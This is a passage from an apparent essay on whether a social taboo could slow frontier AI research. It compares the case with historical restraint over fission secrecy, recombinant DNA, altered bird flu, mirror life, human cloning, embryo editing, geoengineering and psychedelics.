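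Also, Miller's triggers all come from uses of AI. Somebody disgusted by a sex robot might want to ban sex robots, and a sacked accountant might want a law against replacing accountants, but neither has an obvious reason to object to a paper about training language models with fewer chips. Miller relies on disgust spreading from the product to the people who made it possible. That might happen, but the weapons taboos mostly didn't spread that way.

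### From use to research

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let countries develop and stockpile it. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin over the next decade or so. Governments did not agree to ban the development and production of chemical weapons worldwide until 1993, 68 years after the ban on use, and that treaty still allows research on protection against them. Governments agreed to ban the development of biological weapons earlier, in 1972, but most countries still design other kinds of weapons without disgrace.

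The nuclear taboo affected the development of nuclear technology a few times. In 1974 the United States gave up a programme to use nuclear explosions for engineering projects, partly because it might have made such explosions seem normal. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb after public protests, but his successor ordered it into production three years later. After the partial test ban of 1963, the nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on improving their weapons.

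These norms also followed harm that people could see. The one attempt to set a norm before the harm, at The Hague, collapsed in the first major war. Americans turned against the bomb only about a decade after Hiroshima, when fallout reached their own milk. This pattern suggests that a taboo based on fear of superintelligence would be harder to establish, because the disaster its supporters most want to prevent might leave nobody to learn from it. Supporters would have to rely on smaller accidents to persuade people, and the source of those accidents would matter. Fallout came from testing weapons rather than from using them in war, so people demanded an end to the tests. The closest equivalent in AI would be an accident that the public could trace to a company training or testing a new model.

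## Have scientists stopped dangerous research before?

The weapons taboos mostly followed harm that people had seen, but scientists have sometimes tried to hold back their own research before it hurt anyone. Leo Szilard's attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret failed within months. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA and on altered bird flu, then resumed it. Of these four attempts, only the campaign against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) asks researchers to stop with no plan to resume.

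### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium. If each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris. He suggested that physicists might agree not to publish if uranium did release extra neutrons.

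Leo Szilard wanted to keep the results of fission experiments from Nazi Germany, not to stop the experiments. American teams agreed to hold back their papers, although Enrico Fermi was reluctant, and British physicists offered to cooperate. Perhaps a dozen laboratories were doing serious work on fission, so few people had to agree to the plan, but they had to include all the leading researchers.

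Joliot-Curie's team refused. In April, Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported similar work in Washington. He also believed in open science, and his team wanted the credit for being first. On 22 April, the team reported that each fission released three or four neutrons on average (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German government about uranium. The Americans then published what they had withheld. The secrecy had lasted about two months. Physicists published roughly a hundred papers on fission that year.

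A second attempt worked better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay publishing the sensitive ones. Most agreed. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a paper on their discovery of plutonium in 1941, and the journal published it in 1946.

This censorship may have slowed Germany. Fermi's unpublished measurements showed that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. A German physicist got the opposite result, probably from impure graphite, and the German project came to rely on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a bomb project.

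In the United States the research grew into the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Szilard had helped to start it. In August 1939, six months after his letter to Paris, he drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build the bomb. Szilard had wanted secrecy because he feared a German bomb, and when secrecy failed, the same fear made him want the United States to build one first.

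### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique, signed the letter even though it meant giving up the biggest lead in the field.

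Only a few laboratories had mastered the method, although many more wanted to use it. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. Waiting was easier for its opponents because Berg's group had promised an international meeting the following February.

About 150 people came to that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium, and Joshua Lederberg feared that voluntary guidelines would become law. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), called the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people often cite it as a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability.

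The participants agreed to resume nearly all the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The moratorium had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules for the scientists it paid. Boyer had cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech two months earlier.

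NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onwards, as experience did not confirm the worst fears. The rules are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft replacement that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Scientists at first refused to do certain experiments, but for half a century they have had safety rules for doing them.

### Altered bird flu, 2012 to 2026

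In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Estimates at the time suggested that H5N1 killed about 60% of the people who caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Both men wanted to know which mutations might let it spread between people. Their critics feared that an altered virus would escape, or that somebody would copy the work to cause harm.

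In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They then extended the pause to about a year. The researchers whose work was in dispute decided both when to stop and when to resume.

The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After a series of accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. "Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Some virologists complained that the pause had halted useful work on vaccines and surveillance, and NIH let about half of the affected projects continue.

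The pause ended in December 2017, once the health department had a process for reviewing such experiments. By early 2019, reviewers had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. Their most disputed experiments had been on hold for roughly five of the seven years since 2012. This substantial delay affected two laboratories that depended on American public money.

People also disagreed about which experiments the pause covered. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, with NIH funding, put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics thought the pause should have stopped this work. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly decided that the experiment fell outside the rules.

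The possibility that a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic made this argument much more political. President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and in July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published a policy to end it. Officials wrote that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy forbids experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

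The policy has large gaps. It doesn't ban privately funded experiments, and its drafters acknowledge that banning them would take new legislation. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Scientists are also still allowed to use computers to design agents that they could not get federal money to make. Research that only might produce a dangerous result can go ahead after an independent review, so somebody still has to judge whether each experiment belongs in that category.

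Many specialists do not regard gain-of-function research as shameful. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The research has lost much of its political support but still has its field's support, and a different government could restore the funding.

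### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many molecules in living things are "chiral", meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million, and Chinese and German funders also paid for mirror biology. Glass later said that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been at the meeting.

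Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was meanwhile studying biological catastrophes with money from a charity then called Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries about mirror bacteria to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. Over the next two years a growing group of specialists tried to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten all life. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and it might spread through soil and water as well as bodies.

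*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presented the group's conclusions in *Science* that December. Most of the 38 authors had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The first author, Kate Adamala, had shared one of the 2019 grants. Glass told Ornes that he started to feel ill as he realised where twenty years of his own work might lead.

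They asked that nobody permit or fund research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked that nobody make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. Researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make these without mirror bacteria, so the ban would do little harm to medicine.

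Some scientists disagreed. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China thinks it is far beyond present science, and he objects to halting early research on the basis of speculation. The sharpest dispute is over mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. Adamala would not build them, because making a self-replicating mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build them because they could make medicines more efficiently.

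By late 2026 the warning had gained a lot of official support:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders had refused to pay for work leading to mirror life. Britain's main public funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, had recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells.
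- NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had issued a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms "should never be created".
- The American policy of July 2026 classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal money.
- The British government had committed itself to work on reducing the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).
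- An international group that includes the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute was drafting policy recommendations, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes.

None of this legally binds the whole world. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway because they doubt the danger or think they can control it. They advise the United States not to pursue mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to seek China's cooperation rather than organise its allies into a bloc.

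The restraint has held so far, but it has been easy to keep because no researcher could yet create mirror life. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think scientists might be able to do so in ten to 30 years. Doing it within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The high cost does make the funders' refusal more effective, since a single professor couldn't carry out a project that size without funding.

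### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the four cases beside frontier AI.

| Case | Who had to agree | Money at stake | How clear the line was | Substitute | Length of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Perhaps a dozen laboratories | Little in 1939, then vast military spending | Clear: don't publish | None | Two months, then wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA | A few laboratories at first | Mostly grants; industry just starting | Fairly clear: named kinds of experiment | Many other DNA experiments | Seven months |
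| Altered bird flu | A few dozen researchers | Public grants | Disputed | Surveillance and safer experiments, though virologists disagree about their value | One year, then three, then from 2025 |
| Mirror life | A small field | A few million dollars in American grants, plus foreign projects | Clear for a living cell, disputed for ribosomes | Chemically made mirror molecules | Since December 2024 |
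| Frontier AI | A few companies with about 5,000 technical staff, and a much larger field that could replace them | Among the largest investments of any industry | Clear for very large training runs, unclear for algorithms | Existing models and specialised systems, for some uses | None so far |

Research is easier to stop when only a few laboratories do it, but that isn't enough. Fission research involved about as few laboratories as any of these cases, and one refusal still defeated the plan. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, which depend on expensive chips much as mirror life research would depend on large grants. This is probably the most encouraging similarity for anyone who wants a taboo, but it applies to the largest training runs and much less to research into better algorithms.

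The financial difference is much greater. Berg's colleagues gave up some experiments for a few months, before biotechnology had any products to sell. Researchers at AI companies would give up large salaries, and their employers would give up the plans they had raised money on. None of the scientific communities in these cases stopped work that a large industry already depended on.

The substitutes for AGI, such as today's chatbots and specialised software, are less satisfying than those for mirror bacteria. A chemist who needs a mirror molecule can get exactly that molecule without the bacteria, but companies want AGI for its generality, which a collection of specialised systems doesn't offer.

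Drawing a line through AI research raises a problem similar to the dispute over mirror ribosomes. A ribosome isn't alive and a cheaper training method isn't AGI, but both have good uses and both remove much of the difficulty of making the thing people fear. Adamala's side could still fall back on a line that nearly everyone accepts, since a mirror cell either reproduces or it doesn't, whereas AI researchers don't agree on a comparable threshold.

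The Mint column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success on mirror life to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part, the community was small, no state had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers could be persuaded to stop. The first is overstated, since Ellington and Zhu are exceptions, but most of the people best placed to build a mirror cell did come to agree.

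Frontier AI clearly fails the tests on money and state rivalry. AI researchers disagree about the danger, though some prominent ones have become alarmed, and the field is large even if there are few leading companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage, and mirror bacteria, which seem to offer little benefit to anyone. Governments see AI much more as they saw the bomb. The rivalry over AI therefore resembles the rivalry over fission in 1939, while the money involved is more like that in genetic engineering some years after Asilomar, when nobody was proposing to stop the research.

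### A pause is easier to agree to than a taboo

Berg and the flu researchers asked for temporary pauses. Participants lost some months, but they kept their jobs, their grants and their place in the field, and they used the time to work out how to continue. This made the pauses easy to agree to, but a pause in AI research as long as Berg's would delay AGI by seven months at most. Safety researchers could still put those months to good use.

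A pause can also make a taboo harder to establish later. If it ends with official precautions, a scientist who follows them can reasonably say that her work is acceptable. This happened with recombinant DNA, and temporarily with bird flu, until outsiders turned against the research after a pandemic, whatever the pandemic's true cause.

Adamala and colleagues set no date for resuming, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build a mirror organism. Scientists can look for that proof without making the organism, by studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules. An equivalent rule for AI would be harder to follow, since some safety researchers think they need more capable models to learn how to control them.

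The norm against mirror life is only two years old and is still closer to a widely supported moratorium than to a taboo. Nobody has yet had both the ability to make a mirror bacterium and a strong reason to want one. Human gene editing has already been a harder test of scientists' restraint, because they can do it and some parents want it.

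## Have taboos held back technologies that people wanted?

Scientists gave up little by renouncing mirror life, because nobody can make it yet and hardly anyone would profit from it. Two collections of historical cases are attempts to find greater sacrifices, in which people left a technology alone even though they could have gained from it.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, began a list of cases of technological restraint at Cambridge University and introduced it in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. He includes long delays as well as decisions not to develop or use a technology. His examples range from Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built, to mechanised sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also rates each case for how strong the restraint was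 and how well its lessons transfer to AGI, though he calls these ratings subjective.

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. They remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but weapons that nobody built get little attention. Historians who do find such a case may assume the technology would never have worked. People can also overestimate restraint, because engineers who drop a bad idea can look principled afterwards. Few of Maas's examples are taboos. People mostly stopped because of cost, bureaucratic quarrels or a mistaken view of the law, and he credits worries about risk, reputation, treaties or public pressure in only a few cases.

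The other collection, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, has a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using challenge trials for Covid vaccines cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to at least 100,000 deaths.

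Those sums are enormous, but it isn't clear that any particular person or company gave them up. A faster vaccine would have benefited the whole world, but Pfizer would have sold roughly the same number of doses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also points out that regulators have their own reasons for caution, because they get the blame if they approve something harmful and little credit if they approve something good. AI companies, by contrast, expect to sell what they build, and in most countries no regulator has to approve it first.

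### Human cloning

In February 1997 the world learned that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had taken the DNA out of an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep and used a jolt of electricity to start it dividing. They succeeded after about 250 failures. Governments rushed to ban human cloning or to announce that they already had.

Some people wanted to clone humans anyway. In *Human reproductive cloning*, Henry Greely (2020) lists a physicist, two fertility doctors and Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes it receives instructions from aliens. By 2004 Clonaid claimed to have produced 14 cloned children, but it never let anyone test them. Almost certainly none of these people succeeded, because cloned human embryos at that time died after dividing a few times.

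In 2013 a team in Oregon finally cloned human embryos that lived long enough to yield stem cells. Five years later, Chinese researchers reported two cloned monkeys, the survivors of about 80 embryos and six pregnancies. Yet by 2020 people had stopped announcing that they were cloning humans. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, found it odd that they had boasted about it while it was impossible and stopped once it looked feasible. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, still finds no evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

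The law explains only part of this. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* reported early on that fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed the procedure. More have done so since, but Greely notes that many never have. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that the United States Congress considered several bills after Dolly and passed none. Some states did pass bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shut down Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) warn in *Variations and voids* that a country without a cloning statute may have other rules that apply.

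Governments also failed to agree on a treaty, although nearly all of them opposed cloning babies. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001. Some countries refused to ban only the cloning of babies, because that would seem to approve of cloning embryos for research. Others wanted to do that research and refused a complete ban. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Several countries that voted against it, including China and India, restated their opposition to cloning people. UNESCO then considered a binding convention from 2008 to 2011 and dropped the idea, as Langlois (2017) recounts in *The global governance of human cloning*. Governments could get stuck in the same way over AI if they agree that nobody should build superintelligence but disagree about which research to allow.

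Disapproval may have done more than the law to hold back human cloning. CGS, an American watchdog group, lists medical associations and 40 Nobel laureates among those who condemned it. HuffPost's *Should We Really Fear Reproductive Human Cloning?* argues that American state legislators who banned it acted more from repugnance than from reasoning.

But perhaps hardly anyone wanted a clone. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says in Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* that "no one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." Greely can imagine customers, such as grieving parents and vain billionaires. For most other purposes, people had better options. Infertile couples could use IVF and donated eggs or sperm, and from 2007 scientists could turn a patient's skin cells into matching stem cells without cloning an embryo.

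Human cloning would also be dangerous for the mother and child. Langlois finds that most people on both sides of the ethical debate agree that attempting it now would be wrong, because animal cloning fails so often. So cloning is at best weak evidence that a taboo can hold back a technology that people strongly want.

### Edited embryos

Gene editing offers something that more parents want. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable a gene that HIV usually needs to infect cells. A third child with edited genes was born months later. Scientists around the world condemned him because nobody knew whether the edits had caused other mutations that the children could pass on. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

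The reaction was fierce, but it wasn't a permanent rejection. The committee running a summit on gene editing in Hong Kong that week said that the risks were too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a responsible path towards such trials. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes a later *Nature* article in which CRISPR co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier and other scientists called for a moratorium on making edited babies. They still supported laboratory research on edited embryos.

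The law is stronger on embryo editing than it was on cloning. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarises a survey that found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries, though a policy isn't always a ban. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports a survey of 39 countries, of which 25 had a statutory ban. Four more, including China, relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime. In the United States, Congress forbids the FDA to consider a trial.

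No other scientist is known to have repeated He's experiment, but people have begun to invest in making embryo editing respectable. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups that were considering it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign that people wanted to take it to the clinic, and "suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one". Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, according to Bibaleze's Slovenian article *Otroci po naročilu*. Press reports say it has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder says it isn't rushing and will publish its safety results before considering any trial in people.

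Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its cofounder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's New York laboratory, which tests gene editors on cells from embryos donated by affected families. One donor couple wants children without the wife's inherited condition, which causes growths in the gut that can turn cancerous. She had most of her large intestine removed at 13. The couple produced one healthy embryo through IVF but lost the pregnancy. Tie hopes to collect enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban, and argues that if editing can be proved safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it.

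Most scientists still think it is too early, and some doubt the companies' motives. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. But the taboo covered only pregnancies, and laboratory research has since produced editing tools more accurate than the one He Jiankui used. Those tools are weakening the objection that nearly everyone shared in 2018.

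Some of the pressure against the taboo on human genetic engineering comes from people who fear AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has argued for outlawing research aimed at AGI, cofounded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering. In June 2025 it gathered about 100 investors, scientists and would-be parents in Berkeley. He is trying to weaken the sort of taboo that others cite as a model for AI, though it isn't inconsistent to want one technology and fear another.

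### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the closest case to a taboo on research itself. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain only about $10 billion a year, which makes it much less tempting. The benefits are also uncertain. Kaufman's *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned in 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous.

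Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Many feared that governments would use it as an excuse not to cut emissions. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* arguing that the idea deserved serious study. Even *The Future Is the Termination Shock* (Malm, 2023), which is hostile to geoengineering, says that Crutzen's essay broke the taboo. By 2009, scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

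Scientists' reluctance to take up solar geoengineering had lasted about three decades, counting from an early proposal in 1974, but it ended within three years of Crutzen's essay. His reputation made it safe for others to take up the subject. A taboo among AI researchers would have the same weakness, and their field has many more eminent people who might break it.

The resistance then extended to outdoor experiments. British researchers planned to spray a little water from a balloon at the top of a one-kilometre hose, only to test the equipment. Their funder postponed the flight in 2011, saying the researchers had not consulted the public enough, and the team cancelled it the following year. Harvard scientists wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure what happened. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test of their balloon, which would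 not have released anything, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

There were almost no legal barriers to either experiment. A 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention discouraged geoengineering, but it wasn't binding and made an exception for small studies. The opposition worked mostly because large countries won't use the technology without evidence that it is safe, and opponents cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to allow the tests that would provide it. AI Impacts concludes that preventing research can prevent deployment.

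Opponents could put pressure on public funders and advisory committees, but private companies can avoid both. In 2022 an American startup called Make Sunsets began releasing small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico and selling "cooling credits" to pay for it. Mexico's government soon announced a ban. Stardust, an Israeli-American company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, raised $60 million in 2025. Academic disapproval had delayed a cheap experiment at Harvard for years, but it didn't stop investors from funding much more ambitious work.

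### Psychedelic drugs

Research on LSD and similar drugs was once respectable. The psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon and his coauthor James Bakalar counted more than a thousand clinical papers published between 1950 and the mid-1960s, covering about 40,000 patients. Doctors hoped the drugs would help people with alcoholism, anxiety and depression.

Then millions of people began taking psychedelics for pleasure, and the public came to associate the drugs with accidents, madness and the counterculture. Sandoz, which made LSD, stopped supplying it to researchers in the mid-1960s. In 1970 Congress put the drugs in its strictest category, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and a UN treaty followed in 1971. Scientists could still apply for permission to study them, but few did, and funders lost interest. By the end of the 1970s, research on human volunteers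 had almost ended.

Psychedelic research returned gradually. In 1990 Rick Strassman began giving the drug DMT to volunteers in New Mexico. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a careful study of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and many of their volunteers counted the experience among the most meaningful of their lives. Private donors paid for much of the early work, and companies later ran large trials. The FDA put psilocybin on a faster review track in 2018, but in 2024 it declined to approve MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress.

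The law had hardly changed when the research came back, and the drugs were still in the strictest legal category. Attitudes among funders, universities and officials must therefore account for much of the difference between the collapse and the revival. They may not explain all of the collapse, because regulators had begun to demand more rigorous trials in 1962 and many of the early studies were poor.

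The taboo on LSD is the best precedent for Geoffrey Miller's prediction that disgust at AI products would spread to the scientists who study AI. Most people who objected to LSD objected to teenagers taking it, yet psychiatrists lost two or three decades of research. But the psychiatrists had little commercial support, because Sandoz's main patent on LSD expired in 1963 and no company stood to lose much by giving the drug up. Companies had a reason to pay for trials again once they found ways to patent new versions of psilocybin.

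### Why people compare AGI to cloning

Campaigners for an AI taboo usually cite human cloning rather than the other three cases. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the comparison in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that cloning people could have made a lot of money, but that scientists and the public decided in the 1970s that it was disgusting, and it was "super stigmatized and eventually banned". Greg Colbourn, who wants a taboo on superintelligence, has asked how many human clones have been born, and noted that the world isn't a police state.

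The argument has five premises:

1. Scientists could clone a person if they tried.
2. Somebody would gain a great deal from it.
3. Nobody has done it, mainly because people find it disgusting.
4. AI capabilities research could come to seem just as disgusting.
5. Disgust would then outweigh what people hope to gain from AI.

Scientists probably could clone a person by now, though a great many pregnancies would fail. Tegmark's claim about profit is much weaker. Companies clone pets, livestock and polo ponies, and Greely says even those markets aren't large. Nobody has shown that a business could make money by cloning people. That makes it hard to tell how much disgust has held back human cloning, because lack of demand and fear for the baby could also explain why nobody has done it. Tegmark also simplifies the history, since governments passed many bans only after Dolly the sheep was cloned,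 and some countries never passed one.

Like the weapons taboos, the cloning taboo has a narrower target than a taboo on capabilities research would. It forbids creating a cloned child, but it never stopped scientists from improving the technique. While nearly everyone condemned human cloning, they went from cloning a sheep to cloning human embryos and then monkeys.

The most common objection is that AI earns money at every stage of development. Companies can sell chatbots that fall far short of AGI and use the revenue to help pay for the next one, whereas a method that almost succeeds in cloning a person has no customers. Maas found that restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. One of Colbourn's critics added that well-funded companies are already trying to build AGI, which was probably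 never true of human cloning.

Colbourn replied that a respectable cause can become shameful, since eugenics was popular in polite society until the Nazis discredited it. That is true, but eugenics became shameful only after an atrocity. Some people think the memory of that atrocity also explains the taboo on cloning, in which case a taboo on AI research might also require a disaster. Others doubt the connection, because academic arguments about cloning seldom mention the Nazis. A better reply to the money objection might be that companies could keep selling their existing models and would lose only the profits from better ones. But investors have paid for those future profits, and in embryo editing and geoengineering, investors began to challenge the taboo once they saw a possible business.

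The same critic argued that AI is easier to copy. He had seen estimates that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and he expected training an AGI to eventually cost about $1 million. Whoever trained it could then run it on other machines without training it again, so a single rich defector might be enough. AI Impacts draws a similar contrast with nuclear power, since two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single AI system might endanger everyone. Someone who only wants to delay AGI can accept this and still argue that the defector would take longer to build it without a large, open field to learn from.

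AI also shares its tools with harmless activities. The chips that train models were originally made for video games, and an outsider can't easily distinguish a data centre that is training an AI system from one that is updating a search engine. Colbourn answered that a ban would at first need to cover only huge concentrations of chips, and he expected governments to halt hardware development before better algorithms made small collections dangerous. Any IVF clinic has the microscopes and needles used in cloning, but people can easily condemn cloning without condemning IVF because placing a cloned embryo in a womb is a distinct act. A very large training run is similarly distinct, but developing a better training algorithm is harder to separate from harmless work.

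Finally, AI doesn't disgust people the way cloning does. Colbourn's critic doubted that many people had felt disgust at GPT-4. Colbourn thought people might feel it once AI controlled robots that could do their jobs. Another commentator wondered whether Christians might come to object to the creation of minds.

The history of cloning offers Colbourn some support, because people recoiled from human clones before anyone had been harmed, whereas nuclear weapons and poison gas became taboo only after they had killed people. But in 1997 nobody had any experience of human clones. Many people also found IVF repugnant, but the feeling faded with familiarity after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, healthy and much loved. People who use a chatbot to write letters and help with homework are already familiar with AI, and campaigners would have to make them ashamed of the research behind something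 they like.

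## What happened when AI research was itself out of favour?

Parts of AI research have been disreputable before. For most of the 1970s, American computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end, and in the 2000s an academic who talked seriously about building AGI risked looking like a crank. Neural networks are now the basis of all the leading AI systems, and several of the companies that build them say openly that AGI is their goal. The two episodes provide rough evidence of how much disrepute slows a line of capabilities research.

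In both cases, people thought the work was hopeless, not immoral. A researcher who believes a method can't work gives up nothing by dropping it. Under a moral taboo, she would be giving up a method she thought could work, so the disapproval would have to be stronger to drive away as many people. A moral taboo might also last longer, though, because a single impressive result can show that a method isn't hopeless, but people can still object to it on moral grounds however well it works.

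### What Minsky and Papert proved

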